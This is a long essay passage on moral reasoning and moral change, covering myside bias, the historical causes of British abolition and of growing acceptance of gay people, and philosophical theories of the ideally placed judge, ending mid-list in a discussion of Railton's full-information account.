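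Other psychologists have asked whether intelligence protects against *myside bias*, the tendency to seek and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. David Perkins and colleagues (1991) asked people to list arguments on both sides of a public issue. More intelligent people thought of more arguments for their own side, but hardly any more for the other. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) told American students about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. About three-quarters wanted to ban a German car of this kind from American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban an American one. Students with greater cognitive ability were no less biased.

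Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) argued that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. The rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream, and in 107 of the 128 who didn't. More users than non-users improved, but the cream did harm, because 75% of users got better compared with 84% of non-users. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. When the same figures were presented as evidence on whether banning handguns reduces crime, people did better if the right answer suited their politics. This gap was largest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan called this *motivated numeracy*, and suggested that able people use their skill mainly when the obvious answer conflicts with their politics.

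The idea became popular, but the evidence for it has weakened. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found no clear sign that numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large, nationally representative American sample. People tend to favour their own side, and numerical ability doesn't seem to prevent this, but it probably doesn't make it much worse.

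Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. Tappin and colleagues point out that people with opposing politics also start with different beliefs about the facts. Someone who has read for years that gun bans save lives has some reason to look twice at a table that suggests otherwise, as a doctor would at a trial in which penicillin made patients worse. Like Railton, the philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues in Big Questions Online's *Can Our Capacity for Moral Reasoning Be Strengthened?* that people can respond to good reasons without being able to state them. He mentions an experiment in which a hint from the experimenter helped people solve a puzzle, though they didn't notice the hint and gave false accounts of how they had found the answer.

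Jacobson also doubts that brains evolved mainly to win arguments, because someone who convinces the tribe that bears are harmless will soon lose his reputation. This reply is stronger when people find out sooner that they were wrong. They would quickly learn that bears are dangerous, but a person can use a bad argument for eating pigs all her life without anything happening to show her the mistake.

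Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept that people defend their own side, but think this does less damage when they reason together, because people are lazy about checking their own arguments and much stricter about other people's. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle that only 9% solved alone, while about three-quarters of small groups solved it. Anyone can recognise the answer to that puzzle once somebody explains it, but moral disputes often have no such answer. Fu and Mei argue in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, group loyalty, emotion and confirmation bias kept people apart even as their moral views changed. Nora's brother will find the flaws in her case for eating bacon more quickly than she will, but if he has always told her to become a vegetarian, she may not listen.

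## What caused the large historical changes in moral belief

Over the past 250 years, whole societies have come to condemn things they once accepted. Either many people changed, or different people gained influence. Philosophers and historians disagree about the cause. Two of the cases they discuss most are Britain's abolition of slavery and the fall in hostility to gay people in North America and Western Europe.

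### Twelve thousand petitions

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried more than half of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) describes how quickly opposition to this trade grew. In 1783 Quakers petitioned Parliament to end it, without success. Four years later, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the trade, and in 1788 some 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition against it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. By 1833 it had received at least 12,124 antislavery petitions, and about a fifth of British men over 15 signed one that year. Also in 1833, Parliament made the enslaved people in Britain's West Indian colonies apprentices, and in 1838 it freed them.

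The Victorians were proud of abolition. HistPhil (2023) quotes the historian W. H. Lecky, who counted England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's annual output, and by one estimate the effort against slavery cost nearly 1.8% of national income every year from 1808 to 1867. This cost makes it hard to argue that Britain as a whole ended slavery for profit, but the campaigners may have had little to lose.

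People can become willing to sign a petition without changing what they believe. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks that many people disliked slavery long before they campaigned against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he points out that American patriots in the 1770s blamed British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters, which makes sense only if both sides thought somebody deserved blame. Yet almost nobody did anything about it. Brown compares this to eating meat, which he believes most people know is cruel but keep doing because it's what people do. If Brown is right, British people's opinion of slavery changed less than their sense that they had to act against it.

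Some beliefs did change, though. Defenders of slavery used to say that enslaved people were prisoners of just wars whose captors had spared their lives. By the later eighteenth century, critics were treating this as a convenient fiction. People also came to admire strong feeling, which they had once thought they should control. But Brown warns against reading modern views into abolitionism. Nearly all white abolitionists believed in racial inferiority in some form, and most expected freed people to go on working much as before.

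### What each explanation predicts

Peter Singer attributes these changes mainly to reasoning. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares it to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. He argues that early humans had to justify their conduct to the rest of their group and could not do so by appealing to self-interest, so they looked for reasons that anyone could accept. Those reasons also apply to people outside the group.

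In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argues that ordinary people have become better at reasoning. Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, with the largest gains on questions that require abstract thought. Pinker thinks abstract thought also helps people to imagine themselves in someone else's place and to apply a rule to everyone.

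Kumar and Campbell, in *A Better Ape* (2022), think consistency reasoning leads to progress when people first get their facts right and have institutions that let them reason together. Some of these facts are about what a group is like, such as that women can do demanding jobs well. Others are about how people treat the group, such as what happens on factory farms. Kumar and Campbell expect changes made this way to outlast those due to fashion or famous people, because those who change their minds understand the reasons.

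Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to people's surroundings. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that humans evolved to become wary of outsiders when there are signs of disease, violence or scarcity, and that the same psychology allows a more inclusive morality when life gets safer and healthier.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that power makes people confuse what is right with what they want. Her example is Condorcet, a French philosopher who believed in universal human rights and opposed slavery, but wanted to free the slaves only gradually because he imagined they would otherwise form mobs and take revenge. In a 2014 lecture on British abolition, Anderson argued that social movements correct such errors better than private reflection does. Protest forces powerful people to listen and shows them what the protesters are capable of. Societies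 can then test new rules by living under them, in what Mill called experiments of living.

Rahel Jaeggi (2021) argues that moral change starts when a society's institutions run into a crisis they cannot resolve in their usual way, and people struggle over what should replace them. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, accepts many causes, from new technology to social movements, but thinks institutions are what preserve the gains. He argues that societies tend to get better because each generation learns from laws and customs that already contain its predecessors' improvements.

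| Explanation | Prediction for slavery | Prediction for hostility to gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning widens concern (Singer) | Abolitionists argue from general principles and take up other causes too | Arguments for equal treatment spread before opinion moves |
| Better reasoners (Pinker) | Reasoning ability rises before the 1780s | Acceptance rises along with test scores |
| Better facts and consistency (Kumar and Campbell) | People learn about the slave ships and then change their minds | People learn what gay people are like and then change their minds |
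| Safety and health (Buchanan and Powell) | Opposition grows in safe times | Hostility rises with AIDS and falls when the danger passes |
| Movements and experiments in living (Anderson) | Resistance by enslaved people, and free labour afterwards, change opinion | Protest and the example of openly gay couples change opinion |
| Crisis (Jaeggi) | A political breakdown precedes the movement | A breakdown in existing arrangements precedes the change |
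| Institutions (Sauer) | Laws preserve and spread the new view | Acceptance grows faster once the law changes |

Sauer and Paul Rehren doubt that schools are the obvious place to improve societies, even if societies learn in the way Sauer describes. They argue that moral education mostly passes on what adults already believe, so it usually keeps morality stable. A schoolmaster in Bristol in 1750 would presumably have taught his pupils to respect property, which for some of their fathers included enslaved people. When moral education does change people's views, the change need not be for the better.

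### Mill owners and the abolitionists

Rising intelligence scores can't explain abolition, because the rise that Pinker cites came more than a century later. For the eighteenth century, he relies instead on the spread of books and reading. Greater safety is not a promising explanation either, because Parliament banned the slave trade during the war with Napoleon, when roughly three in ten British children died before age five.

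The American Revolution fits Jaeggi's account better. According to Brown, slavery benefited so many people in the British Empire that hardly anyone in power wanted to discuss it. Once Britain and its colonies had quarrelled, each side found it useful to accuse the other over slavery. Brown claims only that the Revolution made an antislavery movement possible, not that it caused one.

Other explanations are economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as industry grew and the sugar colonies mattered less to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied that abolition went against Britain's economic interests, and Brown points out that the abolitionist movement began when the slave trade was at its height.

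Figueroa and Fouka tested the link with industry by comparing antislavery petitions from 9,134 parishes. Prosperous places might have had both more factories and more petitions without one causing the other, so the researchers used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. The location of coal did not depend on local views about slavery. Parishes with these advantages sent more antislavery petitions as industrialisation went on. They also sent more petitions about other reforms, including political rights for religious minorities, as Singer's account would predict.

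Manufacturers seem to have led the way in opposing slavery. They were the largest occupational group among the signatories of a surviving 1806 Manchester petition whose jobs researchers could identify, and they signed earlier than others. Among prominent men of the time, being a manufacturer predicted membership of the anti-slavery society better than anything except being a Quaker.

Manufacturers also had little to lose from abolition. Among members of Parliament in the early 1830s, 30% of those with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with only one manufacturer. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since titled members were no keener on abolition than merchants, even though only 7% of them had such links. Figueroa and Fouka found that manufacturers used more words about harm and fairness in their speeches, even on other subjects, while aristocrats used fewer.

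They argue that industry gave money and influence to people who already held these values, and that these people then made it easier for others to join in. Public morality could change a great deal this way even if few people changed their minds. The evidence that industry led to petitions is good. The evidence about why is weaker, because industrial growth also brought larger towns and more contact between strangers, and because the list of moral words came from research on modern English.

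Anderson's explanation fits some parts of this history better than others. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam objects that the British campaign was not the kind of contest between powerful and powerless people that Anderson has in mind. Most of those who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons, and Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were a small minority of the campaign. Enslaved people had also rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone can't explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807.

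Events after emancipation fit Anderson's account better. When former slaves in the Caribbean grew food for their families and refused to work long hours on plantations, many white observers called them lazy, even though they were working for themselves, which those observers admired in free men. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people's resistance won them more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs. But these events came after Britain had decided to abolish slavery.

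### Why knowing better was not enough

Tam thinks that the British public already knew slavery was evil, so poor moral reasoning could not have been the obstacle. She thinks the obstacle was a *social norm*, a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow because it is the group's rule. In imperial China, many parents knew that binding a daughter's feet was cruel but did it because families of their class were supposed to. In the segregated American South, some restaurants and hotels turned away black customers even though they didn't want to and lost money by doing so. Some of them later lobbied for the law that banned discrimination because it gave them an excuse to stop.

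Before the 1770s, Tam argues, British people took pride in their country's trade, wealth and respect for property, and slavery served all three. Campaigners against slavery appealed to national pride instead of asking people to put morality above their country. They argued that a nation proud of its freedom could not tolerate one person's unlimited power over another. They called the West Indian planters "colonials" to make them sound foreign. They also emphasised Lord Mansfield's 1772 ruling, which stopped a man from shipping a runaway slave out of England. The public took the ruling to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law. Quakers, whose earlier religious appeals had persuaded few outsiders, now addressed the public as fellow Britons.

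The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah similarly thinks that new ideas of honour ended the slave trade, duelling in Britain and footbinding in China. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books reported asking four knowledgeable friends about this and finding them all highly sceptical.

Norms would explain the gap Brown describes between belief and action, and how that gap could close within twenty years. But there is little evidence of what people privately believed. Tam quotes the Scottish writer Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that when the slave trade was growing, no opponent of arbitrary power "ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". She treats this as evidence of a shared norm. Taken literally, however, it means that people thought slavery was just, which is the moral mistake she says they did not make.

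Norms also do not explain how the first campaigners came to reject slavery. Tam accepts that when nobody in a community sees that a practice is wrong, or nobody dares to say so, the impulse to change it may have to come from outsiders or from moral argument.

### From one American in five to three in five

The share of Americans who approved of sexual relations between adults of the same sex rose from 20% in 1990 to 60% in 2020, according to research that Figueroa and Fouka cite. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who thought such relations "not wrong at all" fell from 17% in 1983 to 11% in 1987, during the panic over AIDS, then rose to 67% by 2022. The Netherlands introduced same-sex marriage in 2001, and the United States Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in 2015.

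Arguments for tolerating gay people existed long before public opinion changed. Jeremy Bentham wrote several essays in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries against punishing sex between men, but he never published them. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this as evidence that finding a better moral view does little to change society. But the public could not be persuaded by essays it never saw, so Bentham's case shows more about the fear of ridicule than about the power of arguments. The post instead credits the contraceptive pill, which helped to start the sexual revolution. The United States approved the pill in 1960, three decades before acceptance of gay people began to rise steeply, so the pill can be only a small part of the explanation.

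Approval might have risen because older people died and more tolerant younger people replaced them. Suppose that in 1990 a country's adults belong to two generations of equal size, and 10% of the older generation and 30% of the younger one approve, so 20% approve overall. By 2020 the older generation has died and a new one of the same size has grown up. If nobody changed their mind, 90% of the new generation would have to approve to bring overall approval to 60%.

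Researchers can separate the two causes by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. Dawn Baunach (2012) did this for American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010, and found that most of the increase came from people changing their minds. Robert Andersen and Tina Fetner (2008) found that tolerance had grown within nearly every generation in both Canada and the United States. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used surveys that reinterviewed the same people. On most subjects, people who changed their answer tended to return to their old one, but gay rights was among the exceptions. Many adults therefore changed their minds about gay rights and kept their new views, which nobody can show happened with slavery.

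### Knowing someone who is gay

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come to support same-sex marriage why their views had changed. About a third said they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said they had thought about it more or had got older. People are not always right about what changed their minds. Gay people are also more likely to come out to friends who will take it well, so tolerance may lead to knowing gay people as well as result from it.

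Gregory Herek and John Capitanio (1996) interviewed the same Americans twice. People who knew a gay person at the first interview had warmer attitudes at the second, and people who had warmer attitudes at the first were more likely to know a gay person by the second. Daniel DellaPosta (2018) used a national survey that followed the same people from 2006 to 2010, and found that those who had a gay acquaintance at the start became more accepting than those who had none. This was true even of people whose earlier views made such an acquaintance unlikely, so it is hard to attribute the result to tolerant people choosing gay friends.

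This is fairly good evidence that knowing a gay person changes attitudes, though something else could have led people both to meet gay acquaintances and to become more tolerant. The effect may also be larger than in the contact experiments, where strangers met for a few weeks. Parents already love their son when they find out he is gay, so he is more like a judge's daughter than like Nora's lodger.

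For this to change a whole country, many gay people had to come out. Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo (2019) think AIDS gave them a reason to, because they needed to organise and demand treatment. Fernández and her colleagues found that approval rose more in American states with higher rates of AIDS. They estimate that if the less affected states had had rates as high, approval there would have risen 50% more between the 1970s and the 1990s.

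Hostility to gay people in Britain rose when AIDS appeared, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. But American opinion began to improve while deaths were still increasing, and it improved most in the states with the most AIDS. The American pattern counts against safety and health as the main cause. It fits Jaeggi's view that crises start moral change and Anderson's view that movements do. However, states with more AIDS also had larger gay communities, which might have changed opinion there anyway.

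Comparisons between countries seem to support Buchanan and Powell's account, but they fit Kumar and Campbell's equally well. In a 2020 survey, 94% of people in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* reports that a country's wealth, education and access to information predict this kind of tolerance better than its religion or region does. But rich countries are usually also safer, better educated and better informed, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

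Intelligence scores rose steadily for much of the twentieth century, but American opinion about gay people hardly moved between the early 1970s and 1990 and then changed fast. In Norway, scores fell among men born after the mid-1970s while acceptance of gay people continued to grow. Better reasoning may have helped change opinion, but it can't have determined how quickly opinion changed.

Changes in the law had mixed effects. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 Americans before and after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not changed. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found that bias against gay people fell about twice as fast after a state introduced same-sex marriage itself, but grew in states that allowed it only because of the ruling.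 A law seems to speed up a change that local people already want. This gives Sauer's view some support, but makes it doubtful that institutions start such changes.

### How much of this was reasoning?

Rehren and Blunden argue that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They distinguish two ways it could. Reasoning is a *direct* cause if so many people reason their way to a better view that their changes of mind add up to a change in society. It is an *indirect* cause if it persuades only a few people, whose view then spreads through prestige, laws, money or the wish to fit in.

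Reasoning could change moral beliefs indirectly, by leading one person to organise others, as it did with Thomas Clarkson. In 1785 he won a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. On the ride to London, he decided that if what he had written was true, somebody had to put an end to slavery. He became one of the abolition movement's main organisers. Brown adds that Clarkson was eager to make his name. Most people who later signed petitions need not have worked through reasoning like that in his essay.

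Rehren and Blunden object to the stronger claim that reasoning was a direct cause, which they find in Pinker and in Kumar and Campbell. They first ask how much of the change reasoning must explain to count as an important cause. If it was the main cause of 10% of the changes of mind about gay people, it might count, but at 0.5% it probably would not. They suggest the claim requires, at the least, that progress would have been noticeably slower if nobody had reasoned. The larger the share of the change attributed to reasoning, the more often people must have reasoned about the subject in daily life, and no one has measured how often they did.

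The argument they call the *general line* starts from evidence that reasoning is good at changing moral beliefs, and concludes that it probably caused historical changes too. For this evidence, Kumar and Campbell rely on the small order effects in trolley cases. Even large effects would have been hard to apply to history, because abolition and gay rights concern who counts as an equal, and people can change their minds about trolley problems without considering that question. The experiments on reflection have the same problem, since nearly 80% of the studies in the review that Rehren and Blunden cite used sacrificial dilemmas.

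The *specific line* is the historical argument that people learned new facts, or heard new arguments, and then reasoned their way to new moral beliefs. Rehren and Blunden think its defenders have not even shown that the facts or arguments made a difference. Showing this would require three things.

For new knowledge to have caused the new belief, both must have occurred in the same people. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 learn what happens on slave ships and 40 turn against slavery. The totals would be the same whether these were the same 40 people or two groups with no overlap. Kumar and Campbell mostly show only that information became easier to get. That is weaker evidence than such totals, since the internet has made scientific information far easier to find and the public knows hardly more science than before.

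The knowledge must also have come before the change in belief. The people who bought pamphlets about slavery may already have disapproved of it, and speakers may have joined a cause that was already winning. Finally, nothing else can have caused both the knowledge and the change. A curious person might read more and be more tolerant, and so might someone who had grown richer and had less to worry about.

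Even if new facts changed people's minds, they may not have done so through reasoning. In 1788 abolitionists began to circulate a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson wrote that it filled everyone who saw it with horror. A viewer might have reasoned that she would not want this done to her own family, or the horror alone might have changed her mind. Rehren and Blunden point out that contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice more by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy than by increasing knowledge.

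Rehren and Blunden conclude that historical arguments that reasoning directly caused moral change cannot succeed for now, because the necessary data do not exist. This seems right for abolition. For gay rights, the repeated interviews provide some of this data, since they show which individuals changed their views and which of them had gay acquaintances beforehand, but they do not record whether anyone was reasoning. Still, Rehren and Blunden have not shown that reasoning had little effect, and rival theories also have to meet high standards of evidence.

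Victor Kumar and Joshua May defend reasoning more generally against pessimists. They think critics often attack a caricature of reasoning, in which a person sits alone and deduces what is right. They discuss three ways reasoning can change attitudes to subjects such as charity, gay rights and meat: applying principles, trying to treat like cases alike, and using *social proof*, which means taking other people's views and behaviour as evidence. Kumar and May think reasoning works best among people who trust and respect each other.

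Including social proof makes their claim easier to defend. If Nora's friends all give up meat and she takes this as a sign that something is wrong with eating it, she is reasoning, so views that spread through a network may spread partly by reasoning. But she might also copy her friends only because she doesn't want to be the odd one out. The two cases look the same from the outside, so a version of Rehren and Blunden's question remains.

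The causes may also be hard to separate because they depend on each other. Hermann argues in *The dynamics of moral progress* that in the case of abolition, changes in belief were closely tied to changes in institutions and practices. The best guess for both cases is that a minority recognized the wrong early, through some mixture of argument, feeling and experience, and that a crisis and a movement then made its view respectable. On this account, reasoning played a part, but we don't know how large.

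### The change of mind behind a signature

A Manchester weaver who signed a petition against slavery in 1833 might have signed because he had heard a lecture about the slave ships the week before. He might instead have hated slavery for twenty years and only now felt able to say so, or he might have signed because his neighbours were signing. Historians can often work out when people signed and where they lived, and sometimes what they did for a living. To find out how the weaver's vantage point had changed, they would also need to know what he noticed, what he felt and how he reasoned before and after the change, and almost nobody wrote this down.

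John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s, when he was already a devout Christian, and published a pamphlet against the trade in 1788. Anderson opens her lecture on abolition with him. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Tam replies that he may have changed his mind before the movement started, though historians dispute this, and that the pamphlet shows only when he decided to speak out. By 1788 he had been away from slave ships for thirty-four years and had been a clergyman for more than twenty.

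## Theories of the ideally placed judge, and their problems

The older John Newton disagreed with the younger one about the slave trade, and most people now would trust the older man. But if they trust him only because he agrees with them about slavery, they haven't explained what made him a better judge. They would have to point to something else, such as that he had known life both on the ships and away from them, or that he no longer earned his living from the trade.

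Philosophers have been trying to describe a judge whose verdicts deserve authority for more than 250 years. Most of their theories share a form:

X is good if a judge, improved in ways C, would approve of X.

C, the set of conditions that make a judge ideally placed, might include knowing the facts, being calm or having nothing to gain. It can't include judging correctly, because the theory uses the judge's verdicts to define what is good and would then be circular.

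The formula has two readings. On the first, the improved judge's approval is evidence that X is good, just as a vet's opinion that a pig is healthy is evidence of the pig's health but doesn't make it healthy. On the second, the judge's approval makes X good, so there is no further fact for her to get wrong. Philosophers who accept the second reading define the correct judgement as the one a person would make under improved conditions, an approach called *idealisation*.

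### Seven judges

David Hume described one of the earliest of these judges in a 1757 essay on taste. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted a barrel of wine. One said it was good but tasted slightly of leather, and the other said it tasted slightly of iron. Everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the barrel and found a key on a leather strap. Hume's *true judges* can detect such details. They also have good sense, long practice, experience comparing many works and no prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Hume was writing about art, and he allowed his judges some blameless disagreement, as when a man prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

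Adam Smith's *impartial spectator* is an imagined onlooker who judges feelings and conduct and corrects people's sympathies. Ben-Moshe argues in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that ordinary people can construct this judge from their own experience. They find that others judge them, and that some of those people have a stake in the matter or don't know the facts. Because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they start to imagine what a fair and well-informed stranger would think.

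However, a spectator constructed among slaveholders might be fair to every slaveholder and ignore the slaves. Ben-Moshe replies that people can then imagine a spectator who represents no particular society and therefore considers everyone affected by an act. That spectator would condemn slavery. But Nora's workmate could ask whether "everyone" includes pigs, and a rule to be impartial among those who count doesn't specify who they are.

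In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who know both well prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and said that a pig might disagree only because it knows just its own side of the question. But Socrates had never been a pig, so he didn't know both sides first-hand either.

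In a 1951 paper, John Rawls asked for much less. His *competent judges* need only average intelligence and average knowledge of the world, along with an open mind, an awareness of their own prejudices and a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests. Rawls counted only verdicts that such people reach carefully, feel sure of and don't stand to gain from. He then looked for principles that would explain those verdicts, but he did not say that the judges' approval makes an act right.

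A year later Roderick Firth went to the other extreme with his *ideal observer*, who knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. The observer is consistent, has no personal interests or passions such as jealousy, and is otherwise normal. Firth admitted that any plausible account of this observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how anyone could know what such a being would approve of, or why its approval should matter to them.

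Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person's rational desires are those that would survive if she repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind, without logical mistakes, at moments when they could affect what she wants. If Nora hates the idea of working with geese because one chased her when she was four, her dislike might fade once she has thought often enough about how rarely geese injure adults. Allan Gibbard objected that picturing facts vividly can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who kept picturing what happens to food inside people's bodies might stop wanting to eat with her friends, and it is hard to see what mistake she had been making when she enjoyed it.

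In 1986 Peter Railton proposed treating the ideal judge as an adviser. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that clear liquids would help him more than milk. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

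Theories based on the advice an informed person would give avoid a problem with simpler theories, which are based on what he would want for himself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That self would love to spend the evening on a mathematical problem, but this desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

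| Judge | Experience | Feeling | Reasoning | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's true judges | Long practice, many comparisons | Delicate perception, no prejudice | Good sense | Beauty in art |
| Smith's impartial spectator | Life among other people | Sympathy with all concerned, no personal stake | Knows the relevant facts | Whether feelings and conduct are proper |
| Mill's judges | Both pleasures | Able to enjoy both | Can compare the two | Which pleasure is better |
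| Rawls's competent judges | Average knowledge of the world | Sympathetic understanding of others' interests | Average intelligence, open mind | Particular moral cases |
| Firth's ideal observer | Every non-moral fact, vividly imagined | No personal interests or passions | Complete consistency | Right and wrong |
| Brandt's informed person | Repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts | Her own desires, where they survive | No logical mistakes | What it is rational to want |
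| Railton's adviser | Full, vivid information about herself and her situation | Her own desires, directed at her actual self | No mistakes in choosing means | What is good for one person |

Mill, Brandt and Railton don't directly say which acts are wrong. Clear liquids may be good for Lonnie, but it could still be wrong for him to steal them. Railton moves from what is good for each person to what is morally right by asking what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. If his adviser can't determine what is in each person's interests, Railton can't answer that question.

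### Can one judge know two lives?

Suppose Nora's adviser has to compare two lives for her. In one, Nora leaves the farm to become a hospice nurse and grows alert to every change in a patient's face. In the other, she stays, and after twenty years she hardly hears the lorries. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no adviser could compare such lives fairly. Their arguments differ in detail but run roughly as follows:

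1. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it.
2. What a life is like depends partly on what that person notices, cares about and doesn't know.
3. Some lives require traits, or a kind of ignorance, that other lives rule out.
4. The adviser therefore can't occupy both points of view at once.
5. If she occupies them one at a time, she still needs a further point of view from which to compare them, and nothing says which one that should be.

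Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* sets out two ways Sobel considered for the adviser to try out the lives. In the serial version, she lives them one after the other. But if she lives as the nurse first, she will hear the pigs as a nurse would, and never learn what the farm is like for a woman who doesn't hear them. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she begins the next and gets her memories back at the end. This keeps each life from influencing how she experiences the other, but she is left with a nurse's verdict and a farm worker's verdict, and must use somebody's values to weigh them.

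Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, contrasts this with choosing between flavours of ice cream. Someone can eat liquorice ice cream and then peach without her tastes changing, but a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of "resolute obtuseness" stifles. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

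Several replies lower the standard for the adviser. Norlin suggests that the adviser should know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know, and he thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Gwern objects to the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since no moral theory could guarantee that. He also reports that Anton Tupa rejects the first premise because Tupa thinks a judge can assess a life without taking up its point of view.

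Tupa must be right about some cases. One of Gwern's readers imagines two people who each live for a single day. One spends it reading a good book, and the other is beaten up by baboons. Nobody needs to try both days to know which is better. The replies work for comparisons like this one, but less well for the nurse and the farm worker. A defender may have to say that neither of those lives is better for Nora, or that the answer is only rough. That is tolerable for a theory of well-being, but it means the ideal judge helps least with the choices people find hardest.

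### Choices that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have already done it, and they say that life is wonderful but that she can't understand why until she joins them. Paul's real-life example is having a first child. Paul argues that such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and also changes what she cares about. Beforehand, she can't judge the new life by imagining it. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to judge it by her current values or by those she would acquire.

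Paul's argument is about ordinary people trying to choose rationally, but it also raises a problem for the ideal adviser. The adviser must have become a parent to know what being one is like. If becoming a parent makes people glad to be parents, her approval of parenthood comes partly from the change she is supposed to assess.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which preferences change in the opposite direction. Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. An adviser who has lived either life would recommend the other. More information can't help, because the adviser already knows exactly how you would feel.

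A defender of Railton can reply that the adviser's verdict may exist even if Nora can't discover it before she chooses. That saves the definition but leaves it of little use to her. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. This is a sensible way to think about emigrating, but a poor way to decide whether to work in a slaughterhouse if the worry is that the work is wrong, because Nora's curiosity about her future self has no bearing on what she would do to the pigs.

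### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also doubted that people have reason to follow their informed selves' advice. She thought that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To know everything, her informed self must feel the friends' discomfort, and so wants her to stop. But the woman has little empathy and may not care what a more empathetic version of her would want. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

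Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason to listen to her kinder self. This reply works for people who want to improve in the way the advice suggests, but Nora's workmate, who is content not to hear the pigs, would have no such motivation.

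Shemmer adds that the adviser must wish the person well. If the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, this would suggest that he was spiteful, not that hard work was good for his actual self. Sobel suggested that an all-knowing self might find his actual self so pathetic that he wished him dead. The obvious remedy is to require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for him, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

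Shemmer therefore proposes that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion that his evidence permits but doesn't require, and wants the actual self to follow. The actual self can reasonably decline. Shemmer thinks Railton's theory is coherent only with this requirement, but he argues that the resulting theory no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

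Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, concentrates on things that are good for their own sake. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, so the theory also has to explain goods that don't lead to something else. Zhuang's example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell whether an informed David would want him to go, and argues that every answer damages the theory:

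- If observers can't tell, David's good depends on personal desires that the theory leaves unexplained. Music is good for him because he would think it good, which is circular.
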